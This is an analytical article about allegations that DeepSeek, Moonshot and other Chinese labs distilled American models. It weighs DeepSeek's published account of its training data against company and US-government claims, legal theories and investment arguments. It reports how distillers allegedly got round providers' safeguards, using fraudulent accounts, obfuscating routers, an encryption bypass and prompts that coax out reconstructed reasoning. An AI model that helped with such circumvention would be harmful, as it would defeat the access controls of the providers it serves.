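Some definitions of distillation do not separate collecting a model's outputs from training on them. CNAS (2026) defines adversarial distillation as extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorized access, "to develop AI models" for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. Extraction for that purpose meets the definition even if no model is ever trained on the outputs. CNAS's statement that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented named Chinese companies doing this therefore does not mean that anyone has traced the outputs into a finished model.

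### From copied reasoning to multi-stage pipelines

According to OpenAI, distillers at first focused on copying chains of thought. Mahmood quotes the memo as describing "multi-stage pipelines", which add synthetic data, data cleaning and preference training.

For example, a developer might want a chatbot to write better letters of complaint. The developer collects 1,000 real requests and has the teacher model create synthetic data by inventing and answering 50,000 more. The teacher then marks the answers that are wrong, garbled or nearly identical, and the developer deletes them. The developer trains the student on the rest, has it write two letters for each of 20,000 new requests, and has the teacher pick the better letter in each pair.

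The developer can use those 20,000 choices to train a separate reward model to predict the teacher's preferences. The reward model gives each letter a score. Training adjusts the scores so that 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)) matches how often the teacher prefers a letter with score a to one with score b. A one-point lead means the teacher would choose the higher-scoring letter about 73% of the time. The developer can then use the reward model for reinforcement learning as often as it likes, without sending the teacher another request.

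Outsiders would find this method harder to prove than copied reasoning. A student model trained on a teacher's written answers may pick up phrases the teacher often uses, which outsiders can look for. But if the teacher only chooses between the student's drafts, the training text contains only the student's writing, so the 2025 argument that R1's phrasing resembled that of OpenAI's models would not help detect this kind of distillation.

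### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer before OpenAI wrote the memo. It appears in the latest version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published in September 2025 after peer review.

DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the raw model it later turned into both V3 and R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guo and colleagues write that these came exclusively from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But they report that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. They deny intentionally including OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown" phase, the last part of this training, when developers often use their best material. The supplementary information for the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1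 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has the same wording.

These statements cover only V3-Base, not the later training that turned it into a chatbot, and DeepSeek does not say how many answers "a significant number" was. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it gets proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim to have used "exclusively" web pages and e-books, unless the licensed data went into a later stage or another model. DeepSeek says these agreements rest on lawful authorization, but a provider could have collected ChatGPT's answers and sold them to DeepSeek without DeepSeek ever opening an OpenAI account.

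DeepSeek's next step was R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. The team gave it math, coding, science and logic problems with answers that software could check. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training compared each attempt with the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is how strongly the training encourages or discourages it. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. This method requires an answer key but no teacher model. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

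R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek needed written examples and judgments of quality, and here a stronger outside model would have been useful. By DeepSeek's account, its own models and staff did the work:

| Material for R1 | Amount | Where DeepSeek says it came from |
|---|---|---|
| First examples of readable reasoning | Thousands | R1-Zero's correct answers, which V3 and human annotators rewrote |
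| Further reasoning examples | About 600,000 | An intermediate version of R1, with fixed rules or V3 picking out the correct answers |
| Writing, translation and other general examples | About 200,000 | Partly V3's own training data |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 66,000 pairs of answers | V3, which judged each pair four times |

In its 2025 letter to the House China committee, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's employees had used OpenAI's models to grade responses and filter data. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek's own V3 model did this work for R1. The two accounts conflict if OpenAI was describing how DeepSeek made R1, but they could both be true if DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for other projects.

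The general examples are the hardest to trace. DeepSeek took some of them from the data it had used to turn V3-Base into V3. According to its earlier technical report on V3, an older DeepSeek model generated that data and people checked the results. Outsiders have only DeepSeek's account of this too.

The referees asked about OpenAI's outputs during peer review. DeepSeek's researchers told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report. As reported, the denial covers copied reasoning but not the use of OpenAI's models for grading, filtering or general answers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging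 Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them.

The replications are the best evidence on DeepSeek's side because they don't depend on trusting the company. They make it believable that DeepSeek built R1 without copying o1, but they can't show that this is what happened, because DeepSeek might have copied o1 to save time even if it didn't need to.

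Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the suspicion about o1. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that could not have learned from o1's reasoning because it was released in August 2024, the month before o1's preview. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Large gains are clearly possible without text from o1. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and the experiment doesn't rule out that Qwen2-Math had learned from older OpenAI models.

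Reinforcement learning also depends on the quality of the starting model, because it can only strengthen right answers if the model sometimes produces them. DeepSeek had little success when it tried reinforcement learning on smaller models early in the project. V3-Base, the starting model for R1, was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, which adds that text scraped from the web, possibly including OpenAI's outputs, may be part of the reason. OpenAI's models may therefore have contributed to R1 even if nobody at DeepSeek set out to copy them. But OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek got around its restrictions, which nobody has to do to read a public web page.

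Outsiders can't settle the allegation by examining the training data. In the latest version of the paper, the team promises to release the data for R1's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the web address given is "xxx". The team also says it uploaded the data as an attachment for the review, so the referees may have seen more than the public has. A published critique of the paper, described in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, objects to its "opaque training data disclosure".

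### When a model calls itself ChatGPT

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users posted examples of it identifying itself as ChatGPT. These examples are weak evidence of distillation, because a language model's answer about what it is depends on its training data, and V3 could have learned this answer from web pages. Since late 2022, people have posted many copied conversations online in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT, and DeepSeek has said that V3-Base's training data included many answers from OpenAI's models.

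The mistake suggests that V3 learned from text by or about ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether that text came from a web crawl, a data provider or a program that sent questions to OpenAI.

How much the mistake should raise anyone's suspicion depends on how common it would be without distillation. Suppose 20% of models trained on ordinary web pages made it, compared with 30% of models that their developers had deliberately distilled from ChatGPT. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that V3 was distilled should then raise that to only 60%. (The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

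A careful distiller could also remove the evidence by deleting every answer that mentions ChatGPT or OpenAI and adding examples that give the new model's name. DeepSeek lists "self-cognition" among the kinds of examples it used for R1, which presumably means questions about the model itself. Any developer wants its chatbot to know its own name, so such examples aren't suspicious. But they mean that a model that correctly calls itself DeepSeek could still have learned from ChatGPT.

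Better evidence would be information that a web crawl could not have supplied. For example, OpenAI could include an invented fact, such as the name of a chemist who never existed, in a few answers to a suspected account, and later ask DeepSeek's new model about that chemist. If the model gave the name and OpenAI had never published it anywhere else, the answers had almost certainly reached the training data.

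### What Anthropic and Google reported

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

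DeepSeek's number looks even smaller next to later accusations. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. At that rate, the operators would have passed DeepSeek's total in about six hours.

But 150,000 exchanges could still be useful. If each were as long as the average example in R1's fine-tuning data, they would total about 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.005% of V3-Base's training data. Fine-tuning needs much less data than pretraining, though, and 150,000 examples would be almost a fifth of the roughly 800,000 that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. If the exchanges were instead used to grade pairs of answers, four times per pair, they would cover 37,500 pairs, more than half the number DeepSeek used to train R1's reward model for helpfulness.

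In Anthropic's account, DeepSeek asked Claude for output that looks a lot like training material. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, step by step, which would produce chains of thought even if Claude's real reasoning stayed hidden. Others had Claude grade answers against criteria, as a reward model does. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thought this was "likely" meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

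The grading prompts support OpenAI's earlier claims, because two companies have now reported that DeepSeek used their models as judges. Training is the most natural explanation for the requests, because it would be odd to collect grades and imagined reasoning on this scale just to compare chatbots. This is still an inference from what DeepSeek asked for.

Anthropic did not publish dates for DeepSeek's requests or identify a model that they had helped to train. It made a stronger case against MiniMax, using kinds of evidence it did not report for DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

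Anthropic competes with all three companies and did not publish the underlying records. It also used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported, on the grounds that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. Its figures could still be accurate. Anthropic had the best view of the traffic, and the share it attributed to DeepSeek, less than 1%, suggests that it was not trying to exaggerate DeepSeek's role.

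In testimony to the House China committee, Mahmood cited Google's report of 12 February on attempts to copy Gemini and listed Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms. But Google had not named any culprits. Its report supports OpenAI's claim that distillation is common but is not evidence against DeepSeek.

Mahmood also told the committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1", and that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so any distillation for it must have happened mostly in 2024. "External data" is too vague to count as an admission, since it could mean anything from public math problems to another company's outputs.

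### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US government went further than OpenAI or Anthropic had. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies and stated as fact that DeepSeek had distilled American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". It also described requests going through "third-party aggregators that automatically obfuscate user metadata", which closely matches the memo's description of disguised routers.

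The agencies put DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" and listed twelve American models as its sources. The release dates of those models don't fit:

| When the model came out | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 (20 January 2025) | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| After R1, by the end of June 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February), previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May) |
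| After June 2025 | Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" |

OpenAI never released models under the last two names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out too late to have helped train the original R1 or V3. A generous reading of "mid-2025" might include Grok 4 and perhaps the two August models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it in the period the agencies gave.

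The passage can't be right as written. The agencies may have been using "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in late May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews came out early enough to have contributed to the updated R1, and FDD notes that soon after that update, some developers accused DeepSeek of copying Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2, but only if the distillation continued well past mid-2025. Or someone may have combined a list of every American model DeepSeek had used with a narrower finding about R1 and V3.

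DeepSeek could still have distilled OpenAI's models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available while it was building V3 and R1. But the agencies did not list o1, the model whose reasoning people most suspected DeepSeek of copying in 2025. The capabilities they said DeepSeek had taken included legal work, creative writing and agentic functions (carrying out tasks with software). Math and programming, which made R1 famous, aren't on that list, although both appear in the agencies' account of Moonshot. Only one item, "Writing using CoT drafts", mentions chains of thought.

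Another entry suggests that the agencies did not always distinguish forbidden from permitted distillation. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive license, so Moonshot would not have needed a disguised account to use it.

The agencies did not explain how they learned any of this about DeepSeek. They may have intelligence that no company could get, perhaps from inside DeepSeek. Some of the listed capabilities, such as "functional creation optimization", read more like items from a development team's task list than descriptions of customers' prompts, but that is only a guess. If the agencies have inside information, the advisory is the strongest evidence so far that DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs.

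The agencies may also have relied heavily on the companies. Anthropic announced in February that it was sharing technical information about distillers with other AI labs, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It had also identified some distillers with help from industry partners that saw the same activity on their own platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies may therefore be relying partly on the same records, so their accounts may not be independent. The agencies gave combined totals for the six Chinese companies, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", but no separate count for DeepSeek to compare with Anthropic's.

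The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. If a company recorded the alterations and later found them reproduced in a Chinese model, it could also link its outputs directly to that model's training.

### The replies from DeepSeek and Beijing

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to questions about the memo in February, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*. Little can be inferred from this, because companies often say nothing when a government might punish them, and a reporter's deadline leaves little time for a technical answer. But DeepSeek can address the subject when it chooses to, as it did when it answered referees' questions about R1 because it wanted to publish a paper.

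China's Commerce Ministry replied to the broader accusations in July 2026, after US officials threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation. Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model. CSET, the Georgetown research center that Toner leads, translated the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and calls it the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations against Moonshot. The ministry argued that the accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry rejected the accusation while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

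The complaint about evidence has some merit, since the American companies had published conclusions and a few totals but not the records behind them. The double-standard argument is weaker because DeepSeek's license for R1 explicitly allows distillation, so an American company that distills R1 isn't breaking DeepSeek's rules. The ministry gave no examples of American companies getting around a Chinese developer's restrictions, which it would need to support the argument.

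The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This assumes that distillation is slow. If Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, a short gap between releases doesn't rule out distillation.

The Foreign Ministry responded more briefly to the September advisory. Its spokesperson Mao Ning called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations and smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Mao did not respond to the claims about individual companies or how they had routed their requests, and The Next Web knew of no detailed rebuttal from the companies.

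Neither Beijing nor DeepSeek publicly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight months after R1, though that would have been an easy way to begin a detailed rebuttal. The omission suggests that they preferred not to argue over particulars, which might have invited questions about the entries that do fit. It could equally reflect diplomacy. The Next Web notes that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI later that month and that neither side would have gained from a public argument about training data.

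### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot. It said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models and linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accusation as one of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's own models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the campaign used a "novel" way around encryption.

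This time OpenAI gave figures. The Greek journalist Νιάκα (2026) reported in *Καταγγελίες OpenAI για «αντιγραφή» μοντέλου από την κινεζική Moonshot AI* that OpenAI had detected 16,000 requests in two days. That number is small compared with Anthropic's totals, but it covers a stated period, and the quoted passages of the February memo don't give one.

The campaign's link to Moonshot was less certain. OpenAI attributed parts of it to individuals associated with the company but, Johnson notes, offered no hard evidence for this. Like the memo's reference to accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees", the wording leaves it unclear who was directing the activity. The 16,000 requests alone are also not enough to establish that Moonshot trained a model on the answers.

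## The charge of free-riding and the risk to US investment

OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. In economics, a free rider is someone who benefits from a good without helping to pay for it. The textbook example is a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship whether or not the ship's owner contributed. Each owner would therefore rather let the others pay, and if they all do that, the lighthouse is never built.

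An AI model's answers are only partly like the light from a lighthouse. Someone can learn from an answer without using it up for others. But OpenAI, unlike a lighthouse keeper, can turn people away and charge the rest, and anyone who buys a million answers has paid something for them. The complaint is really that a distiller pays an ordinary customer's price to build a competing model. OpenAI sets its prices for customers who want help with emails or code, and its terms forbid using the answers to build a rival.

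Free-riding in this sense isn't illegal. A café next to a new theater profits from the theater's advertising and owes the theater nothing. Companies routinely copy each other's unpatented ideas, and customers usually benefit. Calling DeepSeek a free rider is a claim about who paid for the research and leaves open whether anyone broke the law.

### Which laws the conduct might break

US law offers several ways to describe what OpenAI reported, and some fit much better than others.

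| Claim | What it requires | Fit with the reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Someone accepted the terms and broke them | Good, if DeepSeek or its staff accepted them |
| Unauthorized access | Getting into a system, or part of one, that is off limits to the user | Possible, above all for people who return after a ban |
| Trade-secret theft | Getting valuable secret information by improper means | Weak for ordinary answers, stronger for hidden reasoning |
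| Copyright infringement | Copying what a human author wrote | Very weak |
| Theft of a model's weights | Taking the file that contains them | Nobody has alleged it |

Toner described distillation as a breach of contract at a Senate hearing entitled "Stealth Stealing". She explained that distillers use models that the companies offer commercially, usually through an API, so distillation is a kind of misuse of a service, like using it to run scams. The breach is using the answers to train a direct competitor.

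Even the contract claim has weaknesses. OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, had accepted the terms, and a person who bought access from a reseller may never have seen them. A lab that only bought logs of other people's exchanges has made no agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI would then have to prove its losses from the breach and collect the money from a company in Hangzhou.

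Copyright is the easiest to rule out. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation doesn't copy the model's software, and that US law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. OpenAI's contracts also assign the output to the customer.

Trade-secret law is harder to dismiss. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers don't qualify because anyone with an account can get them. OpenAI's best precedent may be *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes from a website. Each quote was public, but the scrapers had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj thinks the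 precedent doesn't extend to distillation, because the case also involved copied software code and there is no comparable database of answers to take.

On this view, the answer would change if distillers had obtained full hidden chains of thought. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of that in July 2026. But OpenAI had told the committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's employees extracted reasoning from its models, and in September 2026 it accused Moonshot of a campaign that involved a way around encryption. OpenAI would have a much better claim if DeepSeek's staff got reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden, and not just an explanation the model wrote on request. Toner also leaves open the possibility that a developer who uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data is acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

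The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, may suit the memo's allegations better because it concerns how people gained access to a computer system, though it doesn't cover every breach of a system's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't violated the Act by searching a database in exchange for money, because he was allowed to use that database. For the same reason, a customer with a valid account who ignores OpenAI's ban on building competing models probably hasn't violated it. Someone who returns under a false name after OpenAI has banned them is more likely to have done so. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials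 may also be wire fraud.

Prosecutors could bring charges like these even if DeepSeek had never trained a model on the answers. Just Security also considers unauthorized access a more direct fit than trade-secret theft, but warns that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce.

Toner gave the senators examples of theft in the ordinary sense. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In both cases someone took information that the company had kept internal. FDD writes that DeepSeek stole OpenAI's intellectual property, but it is hard to say which property that was.

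### The argument about investment

Just Security gives a fuller version of Bloomberg's warning about US investment. Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. American labs spend billions of dollars developing their models.
2. The models' outputs carry part of what the money bought.
3. A rival can collect those outputs for far less than the original work cost.
4. The rival gives its own model away or sells it cheaply.
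5. The American labs earn less than they expected, and investors put less into the next model.

The imitator doesn't have to take over the market for this to happen. Suppose a lab can spend $1 billion on a new model and expects 10 million customers, each worth $150 after the cost of serving them. It would take in $1.5 billion and come out $500 million ahead. Now a cheap imitation wins over a fifth of the customers and forces the lab to accept a fifth less from the others. The lab gets $120 from each of 8 million people, or $960 million, and loses $40 million. Investors who saw this coming would have kept their billion. (All these numbers are invented.)

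The argument also holds only if the rival needed distillation to imitate the lab's model. If the rival would have produced an equally good, equally cheap model without it, the lab would lose the same $540 million in income to ordinary competition.

### What the outputs would cost

No one disputes that American labs spend billions. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development alone. CNAS estimates that a single large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI expects that cost to pass $1 billion by 2027.

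The price of the outputs takes more working out. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Claude and the three Chinese companies it accused. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Anthropic's list price for output was $15 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1, one of its most expensive models. If every token had been output, the bill would have been:

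| | Tokens | At $15 per million | At $75 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies | 150–400 billion | $2.3–6 million | $11–30 million |
| DeepSeek, in proportion to its exchanges | 1.4–3.8 billion | $21,000–56,000 | $105,000–281,000 |

The highest figure, $30 million, is 0.6% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research computing in one year. The actual cost was probably lower, because part of each exchange is the customer's prompt, which costs less per token than the response, and because resellers in China offer the steep discounts that Lawfare described.

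Still, comparing $30 million with $5 billion makes distillation look like a better bargain than it is. OpenAI's money paid for failed experiments, methods and whole models, while a distiller gets only text and must still pay for its own chips and researchers. A fairer comparison is with the cost of getting similar text another way. If DeepSeek had hired experts to write 150,000 worked solutions at $50 each (another invented price), it would have paid $7.5 million, at least 25 times what Claude's outputs would have cost. This supports the claim that outputs are cheap, though they replace only one part of the work.

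How large a part is less clear. To show that the volumes matter, CNAS compares them with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed that "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But the shares weren't equal, and even at the top of Lambert's range, DeepSeek's would be only three-fifths the size of R1's fine-tuning data.

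### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm about American investment began with the claim that DeepSeek had built its model for $5.6 million. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called that figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the agencies cite in a footnote. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours used for V3's final training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Initial training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and turning it into a chatbot took 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek later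 put the additional training for R1 at $294,000 in the Nature paper.

The agencies are therefore right that $5.6 million is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent. But DeepSeek had said what the figure left out, and the worst confusion came from people who compared the rental cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets. The gap is much smaller when one training run is compared with another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

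It is also unclear what the agencies mean by the data's "true cost". If they mean what DeepSeek paid for it, the sum may have been small, judging by the prices above. If they mean what American labs spent to make such answers possible, the sum runs to billions, but by that standard every company that builds on someone else's published research also understates its costs.

OpenAI's 2025 allegations do not strictly contradict DeepSeek's reported costs and modest hardware, although FDD says they do. V3 could have trained for exactly the reported 2.788 million GPU hours on text from ChatGPT. Distillation would help explain how so little computing produced such a good model, which is a reason to believe that figure.

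### How much distillation contributes

The three US agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". Toner, who had seen only public information, told the Senate in April that it was unclear how large a role distillation played. She called Chinese AI researchers "genuinely innovative" and said it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese progress rested only on theft.

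The agencies inferred their conclusion from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS argues similarly that these are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them.

That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a weak one for thinking it helps a lot, because a company will spend $56,000 on even a slight improvement to its model. Running thousands of fake accounts takes more effort than paying a bill, so the inference is stronger for MiniMax, with its 13 million exchanges, than for DeepSeek.

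CNAS cites other evidence, though none of it is specific to DeepSeek. A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. Epoch AI found that distillation improved some publicly available models on particular tests. China also has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written training data, which suggests that its labs get such data elsewhere.

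Only training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, could settle how much distillation helped. CNAS explains that nobody has done this because researchers lack both the model's starting version and the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Looking at the finished models doesn't help much, because the pattern in their skills has two plausible explanations. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, either because their makers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or because they put their limited money into the skills that customers pay for.

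Sokhansanj draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's numbers. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies, yet its models are among China's best, so perhaps its distillation was no more than what "every AI company does". This argument is less convincing because DeepSeek could have used other models too. Anthropic couldn't count requests to ChatGPT, the model OpenAI's memo was about.

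In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert passes on the investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that distillation may actually protect the American lead, because companies that rely on copying the leader never learn the techniques they would need to overtake it. Cutting them off would help American labs for a while but might produce stronger competitors later. The replications of R1's method and DeepSeek's own published research make it doubtful that DeepSeek is that dependent on copying.

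### Cheap models and lost customers

DeepSeek does give its models away. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, found that downloads of them from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But a download doesn't necessarily mean a lost sale, because a student who tries R1 on a laptop might never have paid for ChatGPT, and a company that runs a large model itself still has to pay for the chips.

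The pressure on prices is probably more important than the downloads. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", and that everyone in the industry would welcome it given what they were all spending on AI (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The companies whose prices would fall presumably wouldn't welcome it. But lower prices would save OpenAI's customers money, so a loss to OpenAI isn't automatically a loss to the United States.

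The White House's version of the complaint is more qualified. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the models only appear to match, some of the customers who leave American companies for them will notice and return.

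### Everyone does it

American companies also distill their competitors' models. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI, his AI company, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies," Musk said. He answered "Partly" when asked whether that was a yes.

Lambert, who recounts the exchange in Interconnects, calls distillation an industry standard. The Olmo models he helped build at the Allen Institute learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. Before the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent case in which a lab restricted a company's accounts for breaking the lab's ban on building competing products.

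It is fair to reply that breaking the rules is still wrong when others do it too, and OpenAI may have had good reason to overlook a nonprofit lab that didn't threaten its business. Lambert doesn't defend what the Chinese companies did. He objects to the name and would rather call it "jailbreaking or abuse", because he considers the offense to be using false identities and tricking models into revealing what their owners meant to hide.

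It is sensible to distinguish honestly bought answers from those obtained through a disguised router, but the distinction doesn't help the argument about investment. A model trained on either kind would undercut OpenAI just as much, so if free-riding threatens American investment, xAI's distillation does too.

OpenAI also built its models on other people's work. American labs trained on text scraped from the internet, perhaps sometimes against the websites' terms, and copyright owners are suing them over it. Just Security notes that after Anthropic made its accusations in February, Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Sokhansanj says the labs also drew on open-source software, published research and users' conversations, and warns that the industry would become more concentrated if they could keep learning from everyone else but stop others from learning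 from them.

Just Security replies that the cases aren't equivalent. The distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, whereas copyright owners can sue an American lab and win damages. It also argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities away from the Chinese military, whatever the labs may have done.

That is a reasonable defense of government action, but relying on it means largely abandoning the complaint about free-riding. If people stop investing in things that others can copy cheaply, that is as true of newspapers and novels as of language models. OpenAI could answer that nobody uses a chatbot in place of the novel it trained on, while a distilled chatbot competes directly with the original. That answer is stronger for novels than for news, because a chatbot's summary can replace reading the article. None of this makes it less likely that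 DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but it does make it awkward for OpenAI to complain about copying.

### The open letter of July 2026

Five months after the memo, OpenAI signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that defends distillation. The letter, dated 24 July, responded to reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. The signatories describe distillation as "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and place it in a "long tradition" of learning from existing technologies and building on them. They ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

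OpenAI did sign the letter, though late, and appears in the list on Microsoft's website. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls it "a later signer". Forlini reports that it was on the expanded list but doesn't name it among the signatories of the version that Nvidia's chief executive posted. According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by 3 August. They included Google and Lambert's Interconnects.

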